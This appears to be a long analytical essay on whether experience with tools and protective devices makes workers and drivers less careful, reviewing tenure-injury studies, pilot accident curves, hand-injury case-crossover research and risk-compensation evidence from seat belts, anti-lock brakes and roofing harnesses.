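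The injury rate was 10.2 per 100 person-years in the first six months of a contract and 7.2 after two years. Men under 30 had a 43% higher risk in the first six months than after two years, adjusted for industry, region, firm size and similar factors. Adjusting also for earlier experience in the same industry lowered that figure to 41%. The excess risk was 32% for men aged 31 to 40 and 22% for men over 40, with or without this last adjustment.

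Earlier experience in the industry still helped, but it didn't remove the extra risk of starting at a new workplace. Among men over 30, those with less than five years in the industry had a risk about 20% higher than those with more. Bena and colleagues suggest that new arrivals don't yet know the site's informal rules or how their co-workers do things, and that learning this takes at least a year.

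In the Italian data, men with no previous experience had fewer injuries (7.1 per 100 person-years) than men with up to a year of it (10.0). This is probably a selection effect. Most of the beginners were young men in their first job. Those who find a decent, safe job tend to stay in it and are still counted as having no previous experience, while those who find a bad one leave and are counted as slightly experienced when they move to another bad job. Among the over-30s, most of the men recorded as having no experience were immigrants, who may have been healthier than average and had often worked abroad.

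### Departures, worse tasks and unreported injuries

Injured workers can start leaving at higher rates within weeks of being hired. Huizinga, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Association between Occupational Injury and Subsequent Employment Termination*, followed 3,752 new hourly workers at an American appliance factory through a 60-day probation period. Almost a third left before it ended, and more than twice as many were dismissed as quit. Workers who visited the factory's health centre with a work injury or strain were afterwards 2.58 times as likely to leave, at any given moment, as those who hadn't (95% interval 2.12 to 3.15).

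This shows that injured newcomers leave the workforce, but their departure doesn't necessarily lower the later injury rate. If the injuries were entirely due to chance, those who left would have been no more likely than their colleagues to be injured again, and the rate among the remaining workers would stay the same. Their departure makes the effect of experience look larger than it is only to the extent that the people injured early, or their jobs, had a persistently higher risk. The aluminium data suggest that such differences in risk exist, and that experience has a smaller effect after adjusting for them.

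New workers may also be given more hazardous tasks. *Overrepresentation of New Workers in Jobs with Multiple Carcinogen Exposures in Canada* reports this pattern for carcinogen exposure among people with less than six months in the job. Carcinogen exposure is a different hazard from machine injury, but a firm that gives its newest workers the dirtiest jobs may also give them the most dangerous machines. Adjusting for occupation won't fully correct for this, because two people in the same factory can both be "machine operators" while one clears jams and the other watches a dial.

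The strongest evidence that tenure itself may not matter comes from another study led by Breslin, *The relationship between job tenure and work disability absence among adults* (Breslin, Tompa and colleagues, 2008). The researchers used a national survey to follow 64,912 jobs that Canadians aged 25 to 70 began during the survey period, and looked for the first absence of a week or more because of a work-related illness or disability. The raw rate was 4.40 per 1,000 person-months in the first two months of a job and 0.52 after more than two years, an eightfold gap. After they adjusted for job type, hours, education, union membership and several other factors, the hazard for newcomers was 0.91 times that for veterans (0.66 to 1.25), which is no detectable difference.

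This result counts against a large effect of newness, at least for absences of a week or more. The upper end of its interval only just includes the 25% excess at the aluminium plants. But it is strange that adjustment removed so much of the gap. In the same model, manual workers had 2.7 times the hazard of non-manual workers. Even if every newcomer had done manual work and every veteran non-manual work, job type would have produced only a 2.7-fold gap, well short of eightfold. Hours and education also mattered, but they would have had to correlate almost perfectly with tenure to explain the rest. The outcome also included illnesses, which may have built up over years in earlier jobs.

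*Are new workers at elevated risk for work injury?* (Breslin, Dollack and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research from 1995 to early 2018. Four of the six studies of acute injury found a higher risk among new workers. Six studies of muscle and joint problems gave no clear answer. The difference makes sense, since a strained back can take years of lifting to develop, while a blade can injure someone on the first day. The Institute for Work & Health's *Review confirms prevention system’s message about injury risks and new workers* (2019) reports that no study in the review had tried to replicate the claim that risk is three times higher in the first month. In the same article, Breslin says researchers still don't know to what extent new workers' tasks expose them to more hazards.

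Unreported injuries could bias the comparison in either direction. Workers on probation are easy to dismiss, so they have a good reason to hide a cut hand, and that would make newcomers look safer than they are. Experienced workers may also leave a cut unreported because they consider it too minor, which would bias the comparison the other way. Serious injuries are harder to hide, and the aluminium study found a larger effect of inexperience when it excluded minor ones. This is some reassurance that underreporting doesn't explain the effect.

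### Looking for a late rise

It could still be true that people grow careless after twenty or thirty years at a machine, because few of these studies isolate workers with that much experience. Ontario's comparison group includes everyone with more than a year in the job. The Italian study follows each contract for at most six years, as does the Canadian survey of absences.

The British figures cover longer periods in the job and show no clear rise in injuries. Workers with over five years in the job had 2,540 injuries per 100,000, compared with 2,680 for those with one to five years. In construction and the public sector, the longer-serving group had slightly higher rates, but the differences were well within the margin of error. A late rise could still be hard to see in these averages. If a third of the over-five-year group had an injury rate 30% higher than the rest, the group's average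 would rise by only 10%.

Even a clear rise in injury rates late in a job would be hard to interpret, because people with thirty years in a job are also older. Travelers found that claimants aged 60 and over missed about 97 working days per injury, compared with 80 for all claimants, and that slips, trips and falls caused about 39% of the older group's claims. A worker may file a claim at 62 for an injury that would not have led to one at 30, even if they work just as carefully as before.

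*The Impact of Job, Site, and Industry Experience* (Haas, Eiter and colleagues, 2019) offers the most direct evidence for a late decline. Forty-nine people connected with stone, sand and gravel mining, including some students and safety professionals, viewed scenes from a mine on a wraparound screen and pressed a button whenever they spotted a hazard. The scenes contained 101 hazards.

| Time in current job | Share of the 49 participants | Hazards recognised |
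|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 47% | 49% |
| 1 to 5 years | 31% | 58% |
| 6 to 10 years | 8% | 59% |
| 11 to 20 years | 8% | 65% |
| Over 20 years | 6% | 56% |

The late decline, from 65% to 56%, is based on comparing about four people with about three. Haas and colleagues call the decline significant, but in their pairwise tests only the newest group's poor performance was significant. The three or so veterans also did better than the novices. If the decline is real, worsening eyesight or a move into supervision could explain it as well as complacency could.

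The same paper has better evidence on precautions, from a survey in which 2,683 workers at 39 mines rated how far they followed safety procedures, used the right equipment and reported incidents. Those with less than a year in the industry rated themselves highest, with a median of 5.75 out of 6. The median was 5.25 among those with six to ten years and 5.5 in every other group. A separate set of questions about avoiding risks showed no significant difference between the groups. The gap in the first set is small, and new miners may be keener to give the approved answer. Still, the result is consistent with the precaution claim, while the hazard test suggests that people get better at seeing danger over most of their careers. In the invented furniture factory, those two tendencies together gave the veterans a lower injury rate.

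None of the mining data include accidents, so they can't show which tendency is stronger. The workforce records show their combined effect, but mostly over periods that begin after people have had time to drop their precautions.

### The private pilot's "killing zone"

Aviation has a version of this belief, in which the danger comes when a beginner starts to feel competent. Paul Craig, a flight instructor, argues in *The Killing Zone* that pilots are most at risk between 50 and 350 flight hours. The third edition, published in January 2026, keeps this range, which Craig draws from 40 years of accident data, according to General Aviation News' *The Killing Zone Updated* (2026). The proposed reason is overconfidence, because these pilots have mastered the aircraft but have little practice with rare emergencies.

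Craig's original case used counts of accidents. Knecht, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration, asked in *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2015) whether those counts peaked only because more pilots had that amount of experience. Knecht sorted instrument-rated pilots (qualified to fly by instruments alone) into bands of 100 flight hours. The number of pilots in each band who had accidents closely tracked the number who hadn't, with a correlation of 0.845. The number of pilots at each level of experience therefore accounted for about 71% of the variation in the accident counts.

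Knecht then calculated rates from 1,868 serious or fatal accidents between 2003 and 2007 in a sample of 67,687 pilots. The rates still formed a hump, rising after pilots qualified, peaking, and then declining until they levelled off beyond 2,000 hours. In Knecht's fitted formula, the peak comes at about 500 hours for pilots without an instrument rating and about 830 for those with one, both above Craig's upper limit. For pilots without the rating, the formula gives a yearly accident risk of roughly 0.3% at 80 hours, 1% at 500 and 0.4% at 2,000.

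The rise is more reliable than the peak or the decline. Knecht considers the curve fairly reliable only up to about 250 hours for pilots without the rating, which covers about half of them, and about 500 hours for pilots with it, which covers about 30%. At higher hours each band has fewer pilots, so the rates are noisier.

Another problem is that Knecht divided accidents by the number of pilots in each band, which assumes that all pilots fly the same number of hours a year. In this sample, instrument-rated pilots averaged about 275 hours a year and the others about 67. If pilots with 500 total hours fly more each year than pilots with 80, they will have more accidents a year even at the same risk per hour. Annual flying time would have to more than triple between those two points to explain the whole rise, which seems like a lot, but a smaller increase could easily explain part of it.

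If the hump is real, it supports Craig's account of the overconfident near-beginner better than the belief about careless veterans, because the risk falls over the thousands of hours that follow. Most workforce records couldn't show a hump like this. Five hundred hours is more than seven years of flying for the average pilot without an instrument rating, but only about three months of full-time work. In a factory, the whole rise would therefore fall inside the "under six months" band that the British and Italian researchers used. Ontario's monthly figures make such a rise less likely, because the claim rate has already nearly halved by the second month.

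## What injured machine operators were doing when they were hurt

Workforce records show that injuries become less common with time in the job, but they rarely include what the worker was doing when the injury happened. Researchers have to ask injured workers about that, and some of the answers seem to support the belief that people get hurt by the tools they know best.

### Patients who knew their saws

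For *Epidemiology of and Risk Factors for Table Saw Injuries of the Hands* (2023), Herekar, Bokemper and colleagues searched a trauma centre's billing records from January 2011 to April 2022 and found 111 people who had needed surgery after a power saw injured their hand. They interviewed 44 of them by phone. Of those interviewed, 32 (73%) had used the same saw more than 25 times, though the researchers had expected mostly novices and people using their saws wrongly. They concluded that experience doesn't necessarily protect people.

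The share claim clearly holds for these patients. The rate claim depends on something a hospital can't observe, which is how much sawing experienced people do without getting hurt. Suppose experienced users suffer a share s of the injuries and make a share e of all the cuts. Their injury rate per cut, divided by the novices' rate, is

[s / (1 − s)] / [e / (1 − e)]

We know that s is 32/44, but e is unknown, and the answer depends almost entirely on it.

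| Share of all cuts made by experienced users | Their injury rate per cut, relative to novices |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.3 |
| 95% | 0.14 |

The lower rows seem more realistic, because 25 uses is not many. A hobbyist who saws twice a month passes that number in about a year, and a carpenter passes it within weeks. If the typical owner uses a saw 250 times before replacing it, 90% of those uses come after the 25th. That share would fall to 50% only if the typical owner stopped after 50 uses. Some people buy a saw for one project and never use it again, but they account for few of the total cuts.

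The researchers reached only 40% of the patients, which would normally be a serious weakness, but it matters less here than the lack of data on how many cuts novices and experienced users made. Even if all 67 patients they didn't reach had used their saws more than 25 times, experienced users would still have only 0.9 times the novices' injury rate per cut if they made 90% of the cuts.

The same problem affects the figures on precautions. Seven of the 44 patients (16%) had removed a safety mechanism from the saw, 13 had used it on an unstable surface, and 17 had not changed the blade regularly. If only 5% of all cuts are made on saws with a mechanism removed, those cuts are 3.6 times as likely to cause an injury as the rest. If the figure is 30%, they are less than half as likely to, which would be surprising but is compatible with the interviews. To support the claim about precautions, we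 would also need evidence that experienced users remove guards more often than beginners do.

A Brazilian study has better evidence of people knowingly misusing a tool. *Circular saw misuse is related to upper limb injuries* (Sabongi, Erazo and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 104 people treated for power-saw injuries at a hand surgery unit in São Paulo. Masonry saws, which are made for stone and brick, had injured 58 of them. In 50 of those cases, the user had fitted a wood blade and was cutting wood. Of the 58 people, 34 knew that masonry saws weren't meant for wood.

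Sabongi and colleagues report that using a masonry saw on wood raises the risk of injury 5.25 times, but they calculated this number only from injured people. Among patients hurt by masonry saws, 50 had been cutting wood and 8 had not. Among those hurt by other tools, the numbers were 25 and 21. Dividing 50/8 by 25/21 gives 5.25. This ratio compares what the two groups of patients were cutting, and it could be just as high if masonry saws were no more dangerous on wood than on other materials but people mostly used them on wood. The researchers acknowledge that they had no uninjured control group.

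### Injured workers and their colleagues in Shanghai

A control group can supply the missing denominator. *Risk Factors of Acute Hand Injuries in Manual Workers* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,672 manual workers who came to a Shanghai emergency department with a hand injury, accompanied by a colleague who did the same task. If several such colleagues came, the researchers picked one at random. They compared the patients with these colleagues using odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 for first-year workers, for example, would mean that the odds of being a first-year worker were twice as high among patients as among their colleagues.

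| Work experience | Patients | Colleagues | Odds ratio, compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 134 | 145 | 0.92 (95% interval 0.72 to 1.17) |
| 1 to 2 years | 176 | 123 | 1.49 (1.16 to 1.89) |
| Over 2 years | 1,362 | 1,404 | 0.84 (calculated from the counts) |

In that emergency department, 81% of the patients had worked for more than two years, but so had 84% of their colleagues. The odds of injury were highest in workers' second year and then fell, so these figures don't support the idea that experienced workers are most at risk. The pattern looks more like the accident curve of private pilots, which rises after they qualify and then declines.

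The first row is harder to reconcile with the workforce records. In the earlier example based on Ontario's figures, new workers' risk over their first year was about a third higher than the veterans', but the upper end of the Shanghai interval is 17%. Newcomers in other studies may have had more dangerous tasks, a difference the Shanghai researchers removed by comparing people who did the same task.

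But the choice of colleagues may also have distorted the comparison. The colleagues who go to hospital with an injured worker aren't a random sample of the workforce. If people go with friends who started at about the same time, patients and colleagues will have similar experience, and the comparison will understate any real difference. If a foreman or another experienced worker usually goes, the colleagues will be more experienced than the workforce as a whole, and newcomers will look more at risk than they are. Zhu et al. also excluded patients who came without a suitable colleague, and workers in their first week may not have one. Nor do they say whether "work experience" means time in the trade or in the current job.

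Smokers had fewer injuries than non-smokers in the same data (odds ratio 0.83), and that result was also statistically significant. Smoking probably doesn't prevent hand injuries, so an odds ratio of 1.49 from this study deserves some caution too.

The patients and their colleagues differed most in their past injuries. Of the patients, 201 had already had a severe hand injury, compared with 72 of the colleagues, an odds ratio of 3.04. For people with more than two past hand injuries, the odds ratio was 5.15. These workers had been hurt before and still got hurt more often, perhaps because some people or jobs carry a persistently higher risk. Zhu and colleagues add that many people with severe injuries can't or won't go back to manual work. Their leaving could therefore explain part of the fall after the second year.

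### Comparing workers with themselves

The Shanghai researchers could match people by task, but not by temperament or eyesight. A case-crossover study avoids that problem by comparing each injured person with themselves at another time. Researchers developed the design to find out what triggers heart attacks, according to *Case-crossover studies of occupational trauma* (Sorock, Lombardi and colleagues, 2001). It suits risk factors that come and go, such as a jammed machine or a conversation with a co-worker.

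Suppose 100 injured workers each worked 200 hours in the month before their injury and had a faulty machine for four of those hours. If faults made no difference, we would expect about two of the 100 injuries to happen during a fault. If 18 did, the relative risk is

(18 / 400) / (82 / 19,600) ≈ 10.8

Sorock, Lombardi and colleagues interviewed 1,166 people from 23 occupational health clinics in New England for *A case-crossover study of transient risk factors for occupational acute hand injury* (2004), the largest American study of this kind on hand injuries. Half were interviewed within 1.3 days of the injury. Almost two-thirds had cuts, and only 1% had lost part of a finger. The interviewers asked which of seven circumstances had been present at the time of the injury, and how often and for how long each had occurred over the past working month.

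Researchers in Denmark instead compared the moment of injury with the same time on the previous working day, by asking 1,693 people who had come to two emergency departments in 2013 about both times. Only people whose two answers differ affect the result. For example, 220 people had been doing a non-routine task at just one of the two times, about 196 of them when they got hurt and about 24 on the previous working day. Dividing 196 by 24 gives an odds ratio of 8.2. The study covers all kinds of injury at work, including falls, so it is less specific to machines.

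| Circumstance | New England, relative risk | Denmark, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment or material faulty or behaving unusually | 11.0 | 20.6 |
| Surroundings different from usual | not asked | 20.9 |
| Unusual method for a task | 10.5 | not asked |
| Unusual or non-routine task | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Distraction | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Hurry or time pressure | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Feeling ill | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Wearing gloves | 0.4 | not asked |

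In both studies, changes in the work itself had the largest ratios. Hurry and illness, which are states of the worker, had much smaller ones. The most common equipment problem in New England was a jammed machine or part. Unusual methods included using a different tool or the other hand, and putting a hand in an odd position.

However, when Sorock and colleagues asked injured workers what had led to the injury, the most common answer was carelessness, at 17%. Only 8% blamed machinery or tools that behaved unusually. But workers can feel careless after any accident, even when they took as much care as would have kept them safe on an ordinary day.

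A wandering mind is the state closest to no longer thinking about the blade. Of the 133 New England workers who said they had been distracted, 30% (about 40 people, or 3% of all those injured) had been thinking about something other than work. More than half of the 133 had been talking to or looking at a co-worker. The 3% is probably too low, because people notice an interruption more easily than a lapse in their own attention, and may report only interruptions when an interviewer asks about distraction.

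### Most injuries still happen on ordinary days

A high relative risk doesn't mean that most injuries happen under those conditions. Equipment behaved unusually for only 2.3% of working time in New England, and during 161 of the 1,166 injuries, or 14%. The other 86% happened while the equipment was behaving normally. (These pooled percentages suggest a ratio of about 7. The published 11.0 is higher because it compares each worker with that worker's own month, and some had far more faulty equipment than others.)

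Repairing every fault would therefore prevent about 13% of the injuries (14% × 10/11), if this brought the risk down to its ordinary level. Sorock and colleagues give a similarly modest estimate for a workforce where 5% of people injure a hand each year, in which faulty equipment would add 1.1 percentage points.

Overall, 37% of the injured operators reported none of the seven circumstances. The true share of injuries without a harmful trigger is probably higher, because the seven include wearing gloves, which protected people. Someone who collects accident stories will therefore hear many that begin on a normal day. Ordinary work produces many injuries because people spend so many hours on it, even though each hour is safer than an hour with a jammed machine.

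The timing of injuries is a weak test of the idea that attention fades with repetition. *Temporal Factors and the Prevalence of Transient Exposures* (2003), which uses the New England data, reports that injuries peaked between 10 and 11 in the morning and that half occurred within the first three and a half hours of a shift. If monotony were the main cause, one might expect more injuries later in the shift. But these are injury counts, and more people may be at work at ten in the morning than at five in the afternoon. The paper also reports that workers injured two to three hours into the shift were the most likely to report malfunctioning equipment, at 24%.

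### Can injured people remember an ordinary month?

The main objection to these studies is that people remember the minutes before an injury much better than an uneventful afternoon three weeks earlier. Injured people also look for an explanation. Both tendencies would inflate the ratios. In their 2001 paper, Sorock and colleagues describe a related problem called telescoping, in which people remember an earlier event as closer to the injury than it was.

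Short faults are particularly easy to forget, because a worker who clears a jam and carries on has little reason to remember it. In early data from the New England study, the typical equipment malfunction lasted only five minutes.

Some categories also nearly describe the accident itself. The 161 reports of misbehaving equipment included 18 knives that had slipped. Knives presumably often slip without cutting anyone, and nobody counts those slips as faults a month later. Similarly, the unusual methods included "coming too close to a blade".

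In *A Case-Crossover Study of Transient Risk Factors for Occupational Hand Trauma*, Lombardi, Sorock and colleagues (2007) defend their data by pointing out that they interviewed people promptly and tested their memories. They called 29 participants again up to four days later and asked the same questions about the past month. The two sets of answers agreed closely for six of the seven circumstances, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.99, but the correlation for distraction was only 0.55. A person can also give the same wrong answer twice, and the researchers concede that the test showed only that the answers were repeatable, not that they were accurate.

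The Danish interviews took place 15 days after the injury on average, so the answers may be less reliable, although people only had to remember one earlier day. The Danish researchers cite a study that compared workers' reports with direct observation. Agreement was excellent for location, task and tools, but very poor for distraction and rushing. This gives some reason to trust the finding about unusual work, because the circumstances with the largest ratios are mostly ones that people report well.

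Faulty memory could produce this result by itself only if workers had forgotten most of the time their equipment misbehaved. The New England workers recalled an average of 4.5 hours of misbehaving equipment in the past month. For 14% of injuries to fall in such periods by chance, the true figure would have to be about 27 hours, which means workers forgot five-sixths of it. This isn't impossible for five-minute jams, but it is a lot to forget. Even if half of the 161 reports were mistaken, the pooled percentages would still give a ratio of about 3.

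The direction of the ratios is much more reliable than their exact size. *A case-crossover study of work-related acute traumatic hand injuries* (2011) covers 703 hospitalised workers in three Chinese cities, a quarter of whom had an amputation. The relative risk was 110 for malfunctioning equipment, 84 for an unusual method and 70 for distraction. Perhaps faults on heavier machines are that dangerous, or perhaps people who have lost a finger search their memories harder for a cause. In any case, it would be unwise to base a forecast on the figure of 11.

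### Experience and interrupted routines

A case-crossover study compares a worker's circumstances at the moment of injury with the same worker's circumstances at another time, such as the day before. It can't measure the effect of anything that is the same at both times, including experience and fixed habits. If a veteran never uses a push stick, there is no time with the push stick to compare with, so the study can't detect any harm from working without one. These studies therefore can't rule out the claim that workers take fewer precautions as tools become familiar. They can show only whether a change in circumstances affects the risk of injury more for some kinds of worker than for others.

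The Danish results suggest that it does, though the groups are small.

| | Non-routine task, odds ratio | Surroundings different from usual, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 5.2 (2.6 to 10.2) | 9.3 (4.3 to 20.2) |
| 30 and over | 10.3 (5.9 to 17.8) | 32.6 (15.4 to 69.1) |
| Work in changing places | 6.0 (3.3 to 10.8) | 23.5 (10.4 to 53.2) |
| Work in a fixed place | 11.7 (6.1 to 22.3) | 18.9 (9.3 to 38.4) |

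Each odds ratio compares a person's risk during non-routine work with the same person's risk during routine work, so the higher ratio for older workers could mean that their routine work is safer rather than that their non-routine work is more dangerous. Suppose workers under 30 have two injuries per 100,000 hours of routine work and older workers have one. With the odds ratios above, both groups would have about ten injuries per 100,000 hours of non-routine work, so the older workers would be safer only during routine work. We would expect this if practice mostly teaches people to handle what happens often.

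Age is also a poor measure of experience, and the New England figures on experience show the opposite pattern. Faulty equipment, unusual methods and distraction all raised risk less among people with more than three years in the job than among those with less. Lombardi and colleagues found that distraction multiplied men's risk by 8.6 in the first year, 8.5 in the next two and 4.4 after that. Among women, the figures were 23.6, 5.1 and 7.1. For men doing an unusual task, the figures were 8.7, 2.4 and 5.7, with no clear trend. Together, the two studies don't show that long experience leaves people less able to cope with the unexpected.

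These comparisons show that injuries cluster around interruptions to routine work, and that the hours of routine work are safer. Months of routine could still contribute to those injuries by leaving workers unready for unusual events. The same question arises with coding agents. If unusual commands are risky only because they tend to be harmful, a developer's long familiarity with the agent doesn't matter. But if routine leaves people unready, the developers who have gone longest without a problem should be the worst at catching a harmful command.

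One way to separate the two explanations is to look at people who often face unusual events. In the Danish comparison of fixed and changing work, non-routine tasks raised the risk about twice as much for people who worked in a fixed place, as one would expect if routine left them unready. Unusual surroundings raised it slightly less for them, which fits the other explanation. Both differences are within the margin of error.

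Maintenance workers are a better test because they routinely deal with jams and breakdowns. Sorock and colleagues cite research showing that full-time machinery maintenance staff suffer a disproportionate number of finger amputations. They also cite a study of injuries during equipment servicing, in which 60% of the tasks involved clearing jams or cleaning. For these workers, the danger seems to come mainly from having to put their hands inside the machine.

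## Protective devices and the bolder behaviour they can invite

A guard or a brake can protect people whose attention has slipped. But if it also makes them feel safer, they may take more risks, which offsets some of the protection. This is called risk compensation. It is easier to study than familiarity because researchers know when a device was introduced and can compare people who have it with people who don't.

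For each device we need to know whether people behaved more boldly and whether injuries still fell. Both can be true. Suppose a device removes a fraction r of the harm from each risky act, and people respond by committing a fraction b more risky acts. Total harm is then multiplied by

(1 + b) × (1 − r)

and people are still better off if b is less than r / (1 − r). If a device removes 10% of the harm, an 11% increase in risky acts cancels the benefit. If it removes 90%, people would have to take ten times as many risks. (This assumes that the extra risky acts are about as dangerous as the old ones.)

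Leonard Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from a book on traffic safety, measures the response differently:

actual reduction in harm = (1 + f) × expected reduction

The expected reduction is what engineers predict if nobody changes their behaviour. If f is 0, the device works as predicted. If f is −1, the change in behaviour cancels the benefit, and below −1 the device does harm. Evans found traffic measures at nearly every point in this range, so it is useful to ask which devices invite a large behavioural response.

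### Peltzman's claim about car safety rules

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim that protective devices invite bolder behaviour in 1975. In the 1960s, American regulators had begun requiring seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and stronger windscreens. Peltzman fitted a model to accident rates from before the rules and compared its projections with the actual rates afterwards. The model allowed for alcohol, speed, income, the number of young drivers and the cost of accidents.

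Peltzman found that the rules appeared not to have reduced road deaths, according to a review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre. He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents with property damage had increased. We would expect this if drivers responded to their new protection by driving faster or less carefully.

The result depends heavily on the projection. If deaths would have risen for some reason missing from the model, the rules could have saved many lives without appearing to. Crandall and Graham (1984) repeated the analysis with data from 1947 to 1981 and added other influences, such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some sign of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article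 about risk compensation in HIV prevention, goes further and calls Peltzman's results erroneous.

Researchers could also look for the shift after seat-belt laws took effect. Britain made belts compulsory on 31 January 1983, and Harvey and Durbin (1986) analysed monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984. Casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, but deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. If we take these figures at face value and assume that drivers' deaths also fell by 23%, the rise in pedestrian deaths would have cancelled the benefit only if pedestrian deaths had been about three times as common as drivers' deaths. Even so, the belts protected drivers, while pedestrians were exposed to any added risk from faster driving. Harvey and Durbin left open whether something other than the law had caused the increases.

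Belts may not fully explain a similar pattern in the United States. William Evans and Graham (1991) compared deaths in the 50 states from 1975 to 1987 and estimated that belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3%.

Belts reduce a front-seat occupant's chance of dying by 40% to 50%, so an 8% fall in deaths suggests that the laws led about 18% of the people at risk to start wearing them. If those drivers alone caused the 14.3% rise in cyclist deaths, they would have had to kill about 80% more cyclists than before. Researchers who have watched drivers directly have found no change in driving nearly that large.

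### Watching people with and without protection

Streff and Geller (1988) tested how wearing a seat belt affects driving speed. Participants drove a five-horsepower go-kart around an oval track in two blocks of 15 trials, with or without a belt, and half of them switched conditions between blocks. In the first block, people with belts drove no faster than people without. But those who switched to wearing a belt sped up more than those who had worn one throughout. People seem to have responded to the change in protection, an effect that a comparison of two separate groups would miss.

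A Dutch experiment found a similar response on real roads. Geller reports in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* that drivers who habitually refused to wear seat belts put one on at the experimenter's request. They then drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they had without it.

Leonard Evans and Herman measured how much of an added safety margin drivers used up. Participants sat in a stationary car and decided whether they could still cross in front of an oncoming one. When the experimenters gave the car better acceleration, the crossing took half a second less, and people accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, using up about three-quarters of the extra margin. Swedish drivers with studded tyres similarly took a slippery curve faster than drivers with ordinary tyres, but not by enough to use up all of the extra grip.

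The Munich taxi study is more persuasive because it recorded real crashes and assigned the cars at random. Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm (1987) gave some taxi drivers cars with anti-lock brakes and others cars without them. These brakes keep the wheels turning under hard braking so that the driver can still steer. Another researcher had predicted that anti-lock brakes on every German car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. In Munich, some kinds of crash became rarer and others more common, but the total did not change. The drivers seemed to have become less careful on snow and ice.

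Drivers can cancel a benefit of 10% to 15% by taking only 11% to 18% more risk, so they need not have become reckless. Leonard Evans reports that the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still did some good.

*The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, by de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, reports the experiment closest to dangerous manual work. Students standing in for unskilled roofers fixed shingles to an imitation roof with a real 27-degree slope, which a virtual scene made seem 20 feet above the ground. Each student worked without protection, with a fall-arrest harness, and with both a harness and a guardrail, in random order, while sensors on the head and ankles tracked their movements. With more protection, they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer exposed to a fall, and their risk-taking rose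 by as much as 55%.

Hasanzadeh's dissertation, *Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies* (2020), adds that the protected participants had more near misses and that the response was larger with the guardrail. But participants with the guardrail always had the harness too, so they may have been responding to having two devices.

The experiment is good evidence that protection changes behaviour, though 55% more risk-taking doesn't mean 55% more injuries. Standing nearer to an edge is less dangerous when it has a rail. By the formula above, equipment that removed more than about 35% of the harm would leave roofers better off despite a 55% increase in exposure. Students who know they are in a laboratory may also lean out further than a roofer would over a real drop.

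In *Risk Compensation in Construction Workers' Activities*, Feng, Wu and colleagues asked 63 workers on a Sydney building site to rate how protection would affect their behaviour in 15 situations, such as whether a harness would make them walk higher on a steep roof. On a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant much more likely, the averages ranged from 3.60 to 3.87.

In every situation, workers with at least ten years in construction gave higher ratings than those with less experience, and workers who had never been injured gave higher ratings than those who had. That fits the belief that experience and a clean record make people bolder. But the researchers built the questionnaire from unsafe acts they had already seen on the site, and the answers were so closely correlated that the scores may partly reflect how readily each person admits to taking risks. The survey contains no injury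 rates, so it supports only the claim about precautions.

### Drivers who didn't respond and precautions that spread

Several studies of seat belts found no compensation. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory, researchers compared its drivers with those in Nova Scotia and found no sign that the Newfoundland drivers drove faster or followed more closely. Leonard Evans cites a test-track study in which drivers chose the same speed with and without a belt. From these studies and fatality data, Evans estimates that f for belt laws is between −0.1 and 0.2. A value above zero would mean that fastening a belt reminds people of crashes and makes them slightly more careful.

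This is hard to reconcile with the Dutch experiment. The people who most dislike belts may also be the most inclined to offset the protection by driving less carefully. They would be a small part of the driving population, so an average across all drivers might not show their response.

People can also become more careful than they need to be when a danger frightens them. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, a change that might have been expected to cause accidents. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, then returned to their old level over about a year and, as far as the review reports, rose no further. Fear wasn't the only cause of the drop, because the authorities had prepared the public carefully and set temporary speed limits. But the episode is probably the clearest case here of caution wearing off as a danger becomes familiar.

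Sometimes one precaution leads to another. De la Garza and colleagues describe a study of pizza-delivery drivers at two stores. Drivers at one store helped set a goal of stopping completely at 80% or more of intersections, while management imposed the same goal at the other. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. Early in the covid pandemic, people who chose to wear a mask outdoors also kept further from others than people without masks did.

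The researchers think choice makes the difference, and that imposed rules can even provoke people into defying them. But the first result comes from only two stores, so a better manager at one of them could explain it. The mask study compared different people, so it may show only that cautious people take several precautions.

### Hedlund's four conditions

In a 2000 lecture to a world conference on injury prevention, James Hedlund proposed four conditions for compensation. The user must notice the safety measure, and it must affect them by changing how the task feels or how safe it seems. The user must also have something to gain from behaving differently, such as time, and be free to do so. If any of these conditions is missing, Hedlund expects people not to compensate.

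| Device | Noticed | Affects the user | Something to gain | Free to change | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel beams hidden in car doors | No | No | Yes | Yes | Presumably none |
| Seat belts | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Yes | Disputed: some studies find it, others don't |
| Studded tyres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Anti-lock brakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Roof harness and guardrail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 55% more risk-taking |

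The conditions fit these cases fairly well, but mostly because of the second one. Drivers feel a better brake or tyre every time they use it, but they feel no benefit from a seat belt until they crash. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid cites several studies that found people compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that make accidents less harmful. People also responded more to the guardrail than to the harness, which fits this pattern.

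However, "affects the user" could fit almost any result. If drivers had responded strongly to belts, one could have said that belts made them feel safer. Researchers could test the condition better by asking people how safe a device made them feel before measuring what they did.

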